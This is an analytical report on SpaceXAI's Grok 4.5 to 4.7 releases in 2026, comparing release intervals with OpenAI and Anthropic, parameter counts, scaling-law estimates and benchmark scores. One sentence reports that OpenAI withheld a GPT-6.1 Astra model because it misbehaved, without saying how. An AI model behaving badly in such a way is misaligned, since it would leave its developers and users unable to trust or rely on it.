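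The table also leaves out many smaller models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra had all appeared by 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) included them in its test results.

### Four launches in eight days

Grok 4.5 was the first of four frontier models launched within eight days in July. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists the others as GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, which comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. By 17 July, six laboratories had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index: Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot AI (57), SpaceXAI (54), and Z AI and Meta (51 each). In early June only Anthropic and OpenAI had one. Z AI, another Chinese developer, joined them in the middle of that month, and the July launches raised the number from three to six.

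Claude Fable 5 kept first place, which it had held since 9 June, but its lead shrank from four points to one. SpaceXAI's position also weakened quickly. When Grok 4.5 came out, Techzine's *Grok 4.5 challenges the coding frontier* predicted that GPT-5.6 would probably do better, and it did within two days.

Moonshot AI and Meta made the same jump as SpaceXAI in the same eight days, though SpaceX had not acquired either of them. SpaceX's money and chips may have helped SpaceXAI catch up, but its catching up in July 2026 is weak evidence that it needed them.

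Grok 4.6 had company too. According to Axios, Meta released new low-cost models in the same August week.

### Whether Grok 4.7 was early or late

Grok 4.7 came out between two rounds of model launches in September, and headlines differed on whether it was early or late. Decrypt, a technology and cryptocurrency news site, called it late, while *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Releases Grok 4.7 Ahead of New OpenAI, Anthropic Models* (Adeyemi, 2026), an article on the cryptocurrency site CoinGape, presented it as early.

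When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, Fable 5.1 had been out for 20 days and GPT-6 Astra for 18, though most of OpenAI's customers had to wait somewhat longer for Astra. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second. SpaceXAI was then fourth among laboratories, behind Meta.

Grok 4.7 came out one day before the second round of competing releases. Adeyemi's article appeared at 16:59 UTC on 21 September, so people outside OpenAI and Anthropic were already expecting new models from both. Opus 5.5 came out within about 24 hours of the article, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 90 minutes after that, according to The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol came out eight days after Grok 4.7, Fable 5.2 after 49 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra after 57 days at most.

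Grok 4.7 is better described as late. Musk first forecast that it would go on sale on 21 August, 11 days before Fable 5.1 and 13 days before Astra, when Opus 5 was Anthropic's newest model and GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's. Instead, it came out after Fable 5.1 and Astra, the two companies' biggest launches of the season. Its one-day lead over the next round of releases doesn't make up for that, since few companies choose an AI supplier that quickly.

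SpaceXAI's own comparison makes Grok 4.7 look more timely than it was. It compares the model with Fable 5.1 but uses GPT-5.6 Sol rather than GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. Price doesn't explain the choice, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same price as Fable 5.1. SpaceXAI may have prepared the comparison for the planned 12 September launch, when Astra had only just started reaching customers. It may also have preferred a weaker competitor, since Artificial Analysis scored Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

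The one-day lead had a small commercial value. SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as "half the price of comparable models". On 21 September GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so Grok 4.7, at $2 and $6, was half the price for input and less than a third for output. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol the next day at $2 and $10. Grok 4.7 then matched OpenAI's newest Sol on input price and was 40% cheaper for output. SpaceXAI's claim still held against Opus 5.5, which Franzen puts at twice GPT-6 Sol's token price.

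### Release intervals compared

Limited releases such as betas count as releases in the Grok intervals. By the same rule, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, to a limited set of organisations.

Deciding which models to count is harder, because SpaceXAI sells one flagship at a time, while OpenAI and Anthropic each sell several large models at different prices and update them separately. The table therefore gives two counts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases.

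| Releases counted | Intervals in days | Average |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI: Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | 35, 40 | 37.5 |
| OpenAI, top model only: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 69, 75 | 72 |
| OpenAI, every Sol or Astra: also GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 69, 19, 7, 49 | 36 |
| Anthropic, Fable only: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 84, 69 | 76.5 |
| Anthropic, Fable and Opus: also Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | 45, 39, 21, 48 | 38 |

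SpaceXAI was releasing flagships about twice as often as either rival, if only each company's most expensive model counts. With all the large models included, the three companies are almost level, averaging 36 to 38 days between releases. Dating GPT-5.6 from its general release instead of its preview shortens OpenAI's two averages to about 65 and 33 days, which changes the comparison only slightly.

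The wider count is fairer for Anthropic because its Opus releases should count as main releases. Willison noted that Opus 5 went straight to the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking, ahead of the more expensive Fable 5. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 rather than Fable 5.2 for most everyday coding and office work.

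OpenAI's case is less clear. It called Sol its flagship in June, but by September Sol was a mid-priced model below Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol came only a week after GPT-6 Sol, so counting both as full releases overstates OpenAI's pace. The narrow count is also imperfect, because OpenAI had a GPT-6.1 Astra but held it back. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, reports that it did so because the model misbehaved. If OpenAI had released it alongside GPT-6.1 Sol, the company's 75-day interval would have split into intervals of 26 and 49 days.

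Within a single product line, SpaceXAI released updates quickly in the summer, although Meta was quicker. Grok users never waited more than 40 days that summer, while Opus users waited 60 days for Opus 5.5 and Sol users waited about 75 days between the general release of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Sol. Meta took at most 57 days to go from Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.3, releasing two updates at an average of less than 29 days each.

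SpaceXAI's summer pace was therefore fast for a single product line but ordinary for a leading AI company. It looked better at the time than it does now, partly because OpenAI was releasing models slowly. When Astra launched, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI's cadence had "fallen off the breakneck pace" of its rivals. In the 57 days after Grok 4.7, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. SpaceXAI's developer log shows no new flagship up to 13 November, by which time the company was the slowest of the three.

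### Whether SpaceXAI timed its launches against rivals

The best evidence that SpaceXAI deliberately releases models just before its rivals do is that it seems to have done so twice. Grok 4.5 came out one or two days before GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.7 came out one day before Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. This timing is attractive because a new model can rank well before the rival's scores arrive.

If three Grok launches had fallen on random days, the chance of at least two landing one or two days before a main OpenAI or Anthropic release would be about 5%, by a rough calculation. The two companies made main releases on five different days in the 77 days from 8 July to 22 September. About ten of those 77 days fell one or two days before such a release, so a Grok launch on a random day had roughly a 13% chance of landing on one of them.

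That low figure comes from a test chosen after seeing the dates. A launch on the same day as a rival's, or one day after, would have looked deliberate too. Counting any launch within two days before or after a rival's raises the chance to about 26% for each launch and about 17% for at least two of three. Adding Meta, Moonshot AI and Google to the list of rivals would raise these chances further.

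SpaceXAI would also have needed to know its rivals' dates. It had some warning about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had announced on 26 June that a general release was coming. Expectations of new models in September were public by the 21st. But Musk had been posting target dates for Grok 4.7 since July, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably knew more about his plans than he knew about theirs. If any company changed a September date in response to another, it could as easily have been OpenAI or Anthropic.

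OpenAI and Anthropic seem to watch each other. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February. Foxxe Labs' *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI GPT-5.3 Codex Launch Within Minutes*, from a minor website, adds that Anthropic brought its announcement forward by 15 minutes and that OpenAI's followed less than half an hour later. The News International thought the 90-minute gap in September made the rivalry look unusually "deliberate". SpaceXAI was not involved in either case.

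Moving a release date at short notice, without a technical reason, would be good evidence that SpaceXAI timed its launches around competitors' releases. The one possible example is Grok 4.5, which came out a day earlier than Musk expected. If GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, the change avoided a same-day launch. But Grok 4.5 was already in private testing and could easily have been ready a day early, and nothing connects the change to OpenAI.

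Grok 4.7's release slipped from its August date, at least partly because of the training fault. A company trying to get ahead of its rivals would have gained far more from the August date. SpaceXAI was still repairing the model ten days before release, so it could hardly have planned to come out one day ahead of Opus 5.5.

The missed target of 12 September looks more like an engineering estimate than a launch date chosen for attention, because it fell on a Saturday. All three summer Grok models came out on weekdays, as did every rival release in the calendar with an exact date.

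The order of the releases was also settled early. By 28 July, five weeks before Astra came out, Musk had announced both Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7. Counting Grok 4.5, tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* described the plan as three frontier-class models in under two months. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, so even OpenAI could not have been sure of the date.

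Musk may well have timed his announcements with rivals in mind. He published his first forecast for Grok 4.7 on 24 July, the day Anthropic released Opus 5. Unlike a release, a forecast doesn't need a finished model, so it can go out within minutes of a rival's launch, and it carries no penalty if it turns out wrong.

Internal messages or a former employee's account showing that SpaceXAI set a Grok launch date based on a rival's would settle the question, but no such evidence is publicly known. SpaceXAI may have had Grok 4.7 ready a few days before Monday, 21 September, and chosen that day because it expected rivals to launch on the Tuesday. But this could explain only a few of the 40 days between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7.

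## How much larger Grok 4.7 is than Grok 4.6

Grok 4.7 has about 2.1 trillion parameters, 40% more than the 1.5 trillion in Grok 4.6, if Musk's figures are right. SpaceXAI has confirmed the 1.5 trillion figure in writing, but not the 2.1 trillion. The increase probably explains only a small part of Grok 4.7's improvement. It is also a poor guide to how long the model took to make, for which the dates when SpaceXAI finished its base models are better evidence.

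### Where the figures come from

SpaceXAI said at launch that Grok 4.7 had a new, larger base model, but didn't say how much larger. The 2.1 trillion figure for Grok 4.7 comes from a 28 July post by Musk, quoted by Mullick, that also called Grok 4.6 "the 1.5T model". IT之家 compared the two numbers on 2 September and put the increase at 40%.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), a technical description released with the model, supports the smaller figure by placing Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale model family". Both figures are presumably rounded. If each is accurate to the nearest tenth of a trillion, the true increase is between 32% and 48%.

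Musk's figure of 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7 is probably about right. His figure for Grok 4.6 matched the one SpaceXAI published two weeks later. Developers normally fix a model's size before base training starts, and Musk said base training was nearly finished when he posted the Grok 4.7 figure, so there was little reason for the size to change in the 55 days before release.

Grok 4.6 added no parameters to Grok 4.5, so the whole increase came with Grok 4.7. Grok 4.6's launch announcement only implied that it shared Grok 4.5's base, but SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists it as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5", developed from a saved copy of that model.

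The increase from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 was modest by the company's recent standards. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) puts the previous base, V8, at roughly 0.5 trillion parameters, so Grok 4.5's base was about three times as large. Musk has since put Grok 4.8 at 2.5 trillion, 19% more than Grok 4.7.

### What 40% more parameters costs to train

A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic in base training as 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

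The example below is an illustration, not an estimate for Grok. It assumes that the smaller model uses 10% of its parameters for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens. In its EU disclosure, SpaceXAI reported using "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text for Grok 4.5. That is the highest category on the form, so the real number could be several times larger.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations (septillions) | Relative to first row |
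|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion parameters | 150 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 trillion, same share used, same data | 210 billion | 10 trillion | 12.6 | 1.40 |
| 2.1 trillion, same share used, 40% more data | 210 billion | 14 trillion | 17.6 | 1.96 |
| 2.1 trillion, smaller share used, same data | 150 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 | 1.00 |

A 40% larger model can therefore take almost twice as much computation to train, or no more than the smaller one. Developers usually increase data along with size, as in the third row, but SpaceXAI has not said whether it did.

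These totals also don't show how long training lasted. If 30,000 chips each performed a quadrillion useful operations a second, a round figure for hardware of this generation, they would finish the run in the third row in about a week. With four times the data and twice the share of parameters in use, the same chips would need 54 days. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, which SpaceXAI lengthened for Grok 4.7 by an undisclosed amount.

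### How much size alone improves a model

Researchers have measured how a model's predictions improve with size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It cannot fall below the first term, however large N and D become. The other two terms shrink slowly as N and D grow.

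*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original formula fitted it poorly. Its revised formula has a floor of 1.82 and a data term that shrinks faster. The table applies both formulas to the two Grok sizes, again assuming 10 trillion tokens for the smaller model.

| Model | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, 2024 formula |
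|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion parameters | 1.8135 | 1.8819 |
| 2.1 trillion, same data | 1.8104 (0.2% lower) | 1.8788 (0.2% lower) |
| 2.1 trillion, 40% more data | 1.8019 (0.6% lower) | 1.8746 (0.4% lower) |

With the data unchanged, the larger model gives the correct next token a probability about 0.3% higher on average than the smaller model does, so a probability of 50% would become about 50.15%. By the 2022 formula, the earlier increase from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters produced a gain about four times as large.

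These numbers are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The largest models used to fit the 2022 formula had about 16 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Grok 4.6, and used all of them for every token. If we enter only the parameters in use in the example above, 150 and 210 billion, the gain from size roughly doubles but stays below 0.4%. A small improvement in prediction can matter more on long tasks, where one early mistake may spoil hours of work.

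Still, Grok 4.6 had improved substantially on Grok 4.5 with the same number of parameters. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long command-line tasks, Grok 4.6 scored 26.0% and Grok 4.5 scored 15.7%, both at high reasoning effort. Grok 4.7 combined a larger base with longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks, and SpaceXAI has published no test that separates their effects. The longer training is the more likely source of most of the improvement on long tasks, because it targeted those tasks.

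### Why a larger model can have the same price and speed

Most of the largest language models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. Many layers contain separate blocks, the experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The parameters used for a token are called active. The rest still occupy memory but add almost no arithmetic for that token.

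The share of parameters that a model uses for each token, its active share, varies widely. xAI released the parameters of its first model, Grok-1, in 2024 and said 25% of them were active. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max uses about 4%, or 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, according to smol.ai's newsletter digest *not much happened today*. If Grok 4.7 had kept Grok-1's share, it would use about 525 billion parameters per token, more than five times as many as Qwen3.8-Max, despite having fewer in total.

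SpaceXAI does not appear to have published the number of active parameters for either Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.7. The 40% figure therefore describes how much more the new model can store, but not necessarily how much more computation it does for each token.

Grok 4.7 launched at the same speed as Grok 4.6, although Musk had expected it to be slightly slower. One possible explanation is that SpaceXAI added experts but sent each token to the same number of them as before, which would hardly change the amount of arithmetic. The company could also have stored the parameters less precisely. Storing 2.1 trillion parameters at half a byte each instead of one byte would reduce their size from 2.1 terabytes to 1.05 terabytes, less than Grok 4.6 needs at one byte per parameter.

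Speed is also partly a commercial choice. Chips serve many customers' requests together, and a developer can make each answer faster by grouping fewer requests, which raises the cost of each one. Grok 4.7 has a faster, more expensive variant, so the model can run faster than its standard speed. SpaceXAI could have matched Grok 4.6's speed by spending more on chips for each customer.

The unchanged price is even weaker evidence about the model's design, because SpaceXAI may have found savings elsewhere or accepted a lower profit on each token to attract customers.

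### The claim about SpaceX's engineering data

Musk cited SpaceX's data as a reason to expect more from Grok 4.7 than its size would suggest. In his 21 July post, quoted in Basenor's *Musk* (2026), he linked the data to the "2T run", the likely base for Grok 4.7, and said it would "dramatically improve Grok's engineering capabilities".

Musk described a broader plan at a SpaceX staff meeting, which the company posted on 11 August. He told employees that Grok would train on the "sum total" of SpaceX's information, including their own work, and that they would "effectively be the parents of the AI" (Hong, 2026, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*). SpaceX had not disclosed which records it would use or how it would handle employees' data.

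The arms-export exclusion could remove much of the most distinctive material. Basenor expects it to rule out engine designs and guidance systems, while manufacturing methods, structural engineering and much of the hardware for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, could remain. This is the site's inference, and neither Musk nor SpaceX has published a list of what is excluded.

SpaceXAI has not confirmed that any of this data went into Grok 4.7, and its launch announcement doesn't mention SpaceX data. The company named Cursor's anonymised workflow data as a source in the Grok 4.6 model card and posts from X in the EU disclosure, but neither passage names SpaceX's records.

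SpaceXAI probably did train Grok 4.7 on the rocket data. Musk announced the plan two months before the release, SpaceX owns both the records and the AI division, and supplemental training had not yet started when he posted. It is much less certain how much of the data SpaceXAI used and whether it helped. Grok 4.7's score on EEBench, an electrical engineering test, was 11 points above the score SpaceXAI published for Grok 4.6, but only 4 points above Grok 4.6's score at the same reasoning effort. Longer training could easily have produced a gain of that size without any rocket data.

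A training summary for Grok 4.7 like the one SpaceXAI prepared for Grok 4.6 could settle the matter. Comparing versions of the model trained with and without the SpaceX data would show how much the data helped.

### When Grok 4.7's training began

SpaceXAI has given no start date for Grok 4.7's base run, which Musk expected to end in late July, before the 40-day interval began.

The training time of the previous base, V9-Medium, gives a rough estimate of when Grok 4.7's run started. The model card for Grok 4.6 gives January 2026 as the cutoff for its base training data, and Musk announced around 25 May that V9-Medium had finished training. If that run began once the data was complete, it took at most about 16 weeks. A model 40% larger, trained on the same chips with the same data and share of active parameters, would take up to 23 weeks, so Grok 4.7's run would have started as early as mid-February,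 shortly after SpaceX bought xAI.

With more chips, SpaceXAI could have started training later. If it waited until V9-Medium was finished and then moved its chips to the new run, training began in late May and took about nine weeks. The company could also have saved time by enlarging V9-Medium, for instance by copying some of its experts and training them further, instead of starting from random numbers. Musk's June plan for models "trained entirely from scratch" suggests it did not, but SpaceXAI has described the base only as new. A start between mid-February and late May seems most likely, which would mean Grok 4.7 took roughly four to seven months to make.

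Musk's posts suggest that SpaceXAI was finishing a new base about every eight or nine weeks. V9-Medium was done by late May, he expected the base for Grok 4.7 in late July, and in mid-September he said Grok 4.8 would finish training that week, before its reinforcement learning. Customers waited somewhat longer for new bases. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, each the first release on its base, came out 75 days apart. The 40-day interval is shorter because SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, an improved version of the older base, in between.

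## What company tests and outside tests found

Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on all seven tests in SpaceXAI's launch table and nearly doubled its score on long command-line tasks. Part of the improvement came from running the newer model at a higher reasoning effort. On the Intelligence Index, the broadest outside measure, Grok 4.7 reportedly gained 2 points in 40 days, while Grok 4.6 had gained 5 points in 35 days.

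### SpaceXAI's launch results

SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort on every test except DeepSWE, where it used high effort. Grok 4.6 ran at high effort, and the two rival models ran at max.

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Long coding tasks of the kind programmers do in Cursor | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
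| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete large software engineering tasks from start to finish | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench | Design circuits and other hardware that would work physically | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce spreadsheets, memos and slides for business projects | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do hard technical work through a command line | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
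| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Carry out multi-step legal work on client files | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Reason about clinical cases | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Fable 5.1 led four of the tests, Grok 4.7 led two and GPT-5.6 Sol led one. Fable's tokens cost at least five times as much as Grok's, so SpaceXAI's description of Grok 4.7 as "highly competitive in its class" is fair if "class" means models at a similar price.

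AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, with thousands of input files, according to *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. It scores models relative to one another on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their direct comparisons.

Grok's large lead in legal work deserves some caution. A model gets credit for a task only if its work passes every item on an expert's checklist, which magnifies small differences. If a checklist had 20 items, a model that got each one right 95% of the time would pass about 36% of tasks, while one that got each right 90% of the time would pass about 12%. The rivals' scores also look odd. SpaceXAI's model card for Grok 4.6 gave the older Fable 5 a score of 11.3% on this test, but SpaceXAI later gave Fable 5.1 only 6.7%.

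Cursor, which SpaceX has owned since August, wrote CursorBench and ran it on Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI had trained that model partly on records of Cursor customers' work, so Grok could have an advantage on tasks drawn from the same kind of work. Even so, Fable 5.1 scored 5.5 points higher than Grok 4.7.

The announcement's main table leaves out GPT-6 Astra, but a chart further down includes its score on GDPval, a test of tasks from professions such as law and nursing. Astra scored 1,542, below Grok 4.7 (1,695) and Grok 4.6 (1,605). That result is not typical of Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked it second of all models on the Intelligence Index and first on two science tests.

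### Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.6 at equal effort

SpaceXAI had better scores for Grok 4.6 than some it used in the launch table, including an EEBench score at the xhigh setting. It may have used scores from the high setting because it had tested Grok 4.6 most widely there.

Five of the tests have enough published scores for a comparison at equal effort.

| Test | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, xhigh | Grok 4.7 | Gain at equal effort |
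|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEBench | 53.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% (xhigh) | 4.0 points |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.2% | 67.0% | 71.0% (high) | 5.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 17.2% | 38.0% (xhigh) | About 21 points |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 1,546 | 1,538 | 1,657 (xhigh) | About 120 Elo |
| GDPval | 1,605 | 1,661 | 1,695 (xhigh) | About 35 Elo |

The xhigh scores for Grok 4.6 in the last three rows come from Artificial Analysis, which published them separately from SpaceXAI's table. The gains in those rows are approximate, because the harness may differ and Elo ratings drift as new models join the comparison. For example, Fable 5.1's Briefcase rating fell from 1,678 in SpaceXAI's table to 1,669 by December.

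The xhigh setting explains most of the apparent gain on EEBench and more than half of the gain on GDPval. It explains little or none of the gain on AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench, where Grok 4.6 scored no better at xhigh than at high.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is the best evidence that Grok 4.7 is much better than Grok 4.6 at some kinds of work. The test has only 66 tasks, so each is worth about 1.5 points, but Grok 4.7 solved the equivalent of 12 to 14 more than Grok 4.6, which is too many to attribute to luck. The gain also fits the emphasis on long problems in Grok 4.7's training.

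Effort probably had little effect on CursorBench scores. Moving from high to xhigh raised Grok 4.6's score on version 3.2 by only 0.9 points, although effort could matter more on the longer tasks in version 4.0. The legal and clinical tests have no published xhigh scores for Grok 4.6.

### How much each interval bought

SpaceXAI tested both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 at high effort, so the gains from the 35-day interval don't come from a higher effort setting. The table compares them with the gains from the next 40 days. An asterisk marks pairs where the newer model ran at a higher setting.

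| Test | Grok 4.5 to 4.6 (35 days) | Grok 4.6 to 4.7 (40 days) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 54.0% to 65.9% | 65.2% to 71.0% |
| EEBench | 50.9% to 53.0% | 60.0% to 64.0% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 12.9% to 15.8% | 15.8% to 19.6%* |
| Terminal-Bench | 15.7% to 26.0% (version 3.0) | 20.3% to 38.0%* (version 4.0) |
| AA-Briefcase | 1,313 to 1,577 (first version) | 1,546 to 1,657* (version 1.1) |
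| GDPval | 1,526 to 1,753 | 1,605 to 1,695* |
| Intelligence Index | 56 to 61 | 44 to 46* (reported) |

DeepSWE is the cleanest comparison, because all three models ran the same version at the same effort. Grok 4.6 failed about a quarter fewer tasks than Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 failed about a sixth fewer than Grok 4.6. Scores can vary by about a point between runs. SpaceXAI has published both 65.2% and 65.9% for Grok 4.6 at high effort, and 53% and 54% for Grok 4.5.

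Grok therefore improved more in the first interval on software engineering and office work, and more in the second on command-line work and circuit design. Only Grok 4.7 had a new base model, so a new base evidently doesn't guarantee a bigger improvement than better training of the old one.

None of the seven launch tests measures plain factual recall, which a larger base should improve most directly. When SpaceXAI tripled the size of the model for Grok 4.5, accuracy on a recall test called AA-Omniscience rose from 35% to 52%, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). The hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, also rose, from 25% to 54%. Scores for Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 on the same version of that test would be better evidence of the larger base's effect than anything in the launch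 table.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on its index on launch day, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Opus 5 (63) and Fable 5 (62). The firm called this a gain of 5 points over Grok 4.5, which implies a score of 56 for that model. But Grok 4.5 had scored 54 in July, which would make the gain 7 points. Between the July test and the Grok 4.6 test, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers. That changed most models' scores by less than a point and one model's by 2.7, so it may account for the difference.

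The firm reportedly scored Grok 4.7 at 46 and Grok 4.6 at 44 on a later version of the index. On its separate Coding Agent Index, Grok 4.7 reportedly scored 56 and Grok 4.6 scored 47. These four scores are less firmly established than the Briefcase ratings, which SpaceXAI also published. If the four scores are right, Grok 4.7 improved much more at coding than overall.

The higher effort setting alone could have produced the 2-point difference. On version 4.3 of the index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points more at its highest effort than at its lowest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 20 points more. Those gaps average 2.5 and 5 points for each of the four steps from low to max.

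SpaceXAI also tests whether its models can do the company's own development work, which could shorten the time between later releases. On 29 such tasks, including finding faults in training runs and debugging the systems that run them, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% and Grok 4.5 scored 57.1%, a difference of about one task. In a separate trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to speed up the software that serves it to users. It worked through 297 ideas and proposed seven changes. SpaceXAI adopted three, which made the model 1.5% faster at writing and 3.1% faster at reading prompts. These gains are useful for five hours of work, but far too small to explain a new model every five or six weeks.

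### Why scores from different index versions don't join up

Grok 4.6 has had three very different scores on the Intelligence Index.

| Index version | Grok 4.6's score | Effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, August | 61 | High | $0.84 |
| A later version | 44 (reported) | High | $1.86 (reported) |
| 5.0.2, by December | 31 | Xhigh | $4.68 |

Artificial Analysis replaced easy tests with hard ones as the leading models approached full marks, so the lower score does not mean the model lost half its ability in four months. On 4 September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long documents. Grok 4.6 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond and 17.2% on GDP.pdf. If each counted for 5% of the index, replacing GPQA Diamond with GDP.pdf would lower the model's total by 3.8 points.

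Version 5, released on 27 October, added FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research work. It removed GDPval, on which Grok 4.6 had ranked second in August. Grok 4.6 solves about 3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

Even a test that keeps its name can change completely. Grok 4.6 scores 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 17.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

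The 5 points gained on one version of the index therefore can't be added to the 2 gained on another, and the fall from 61 to 46 doesn't show a decline between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7. The same improvement on a test can also change the index by different amounts in different versions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives Terminal-Bench 4.0 a weight of 10% in version 5, so a 20-point gain on that test adds 2 points to the index but would add nothing in a version without the test.

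Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, points out that Artificial Analysis freezes the Briefcase Elo rating it uses for a model's index score, while the rating it displays can keep changing. Recalculating the index from the displayed results can therefore give a slightly different total.

With version 5, the firm also launched a Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. Placing Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on that scale would be a much better way to compare the two intervals.

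SpaceXAI's position on version 5 looks weak. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Grok 4.6 scored 31, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

Grok 4.7's score can only be estimated as between about 33 and 50. It can't have scored above 50 in October, or it would have ranked ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. The lower figure is Grok 4.6's score of 31, raised to reflect only Grok 4.7's improvement on Terminal-Bench. The true score is probably nearer the bottom of the range, since the reported gain over Grok 4.6 was so small.

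### A higher cost per task at the same token price

Completing one Intelligence Index task reportedly cost $3.74 with Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort, twice the $1.86 it cost with Grok 4.6 at high effort, even though the token price had not changed.

Input accounts for most of the cost because an agent rereads the whole conversation after each step, such as running a program, with the result added. On version 5.0.2 of the index, Grok 4.6 took in 4.55 billion tokens and produced 79.9 million, according to Artificial Analysis. At $6 per million, the output cost about $480. The input cost about $2,300 if SpaceXAI charged all of it at the discounted rate for stored text, and $9,100 if it charged the full rate. Output was therefore at most about a sixth of the bill, leaving aside the higher rates for very long prompts.

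The model rereads its earlier work at each turn, so total input grows much faster than the number of turns. The figures below assume that every turn adds 4,000 tokens.

| Turns in the task | Total input tokens | Relative to first row |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5.7 million | 1.0 |
| 75 | 11.4 million | 2.0 |
| 103 | 21.4 million | 3.7 |

On AA-Briefcase, Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, while Claude Opus 5 took about 103 and used four times as many input tokens.

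A task would cost twice as much with Grok 4.7 as with Grok 4.6 if Grok 4.7 took only about 40% more turns. The longer work and more careful checking that SpaceXAI advertises would both take extra turns.

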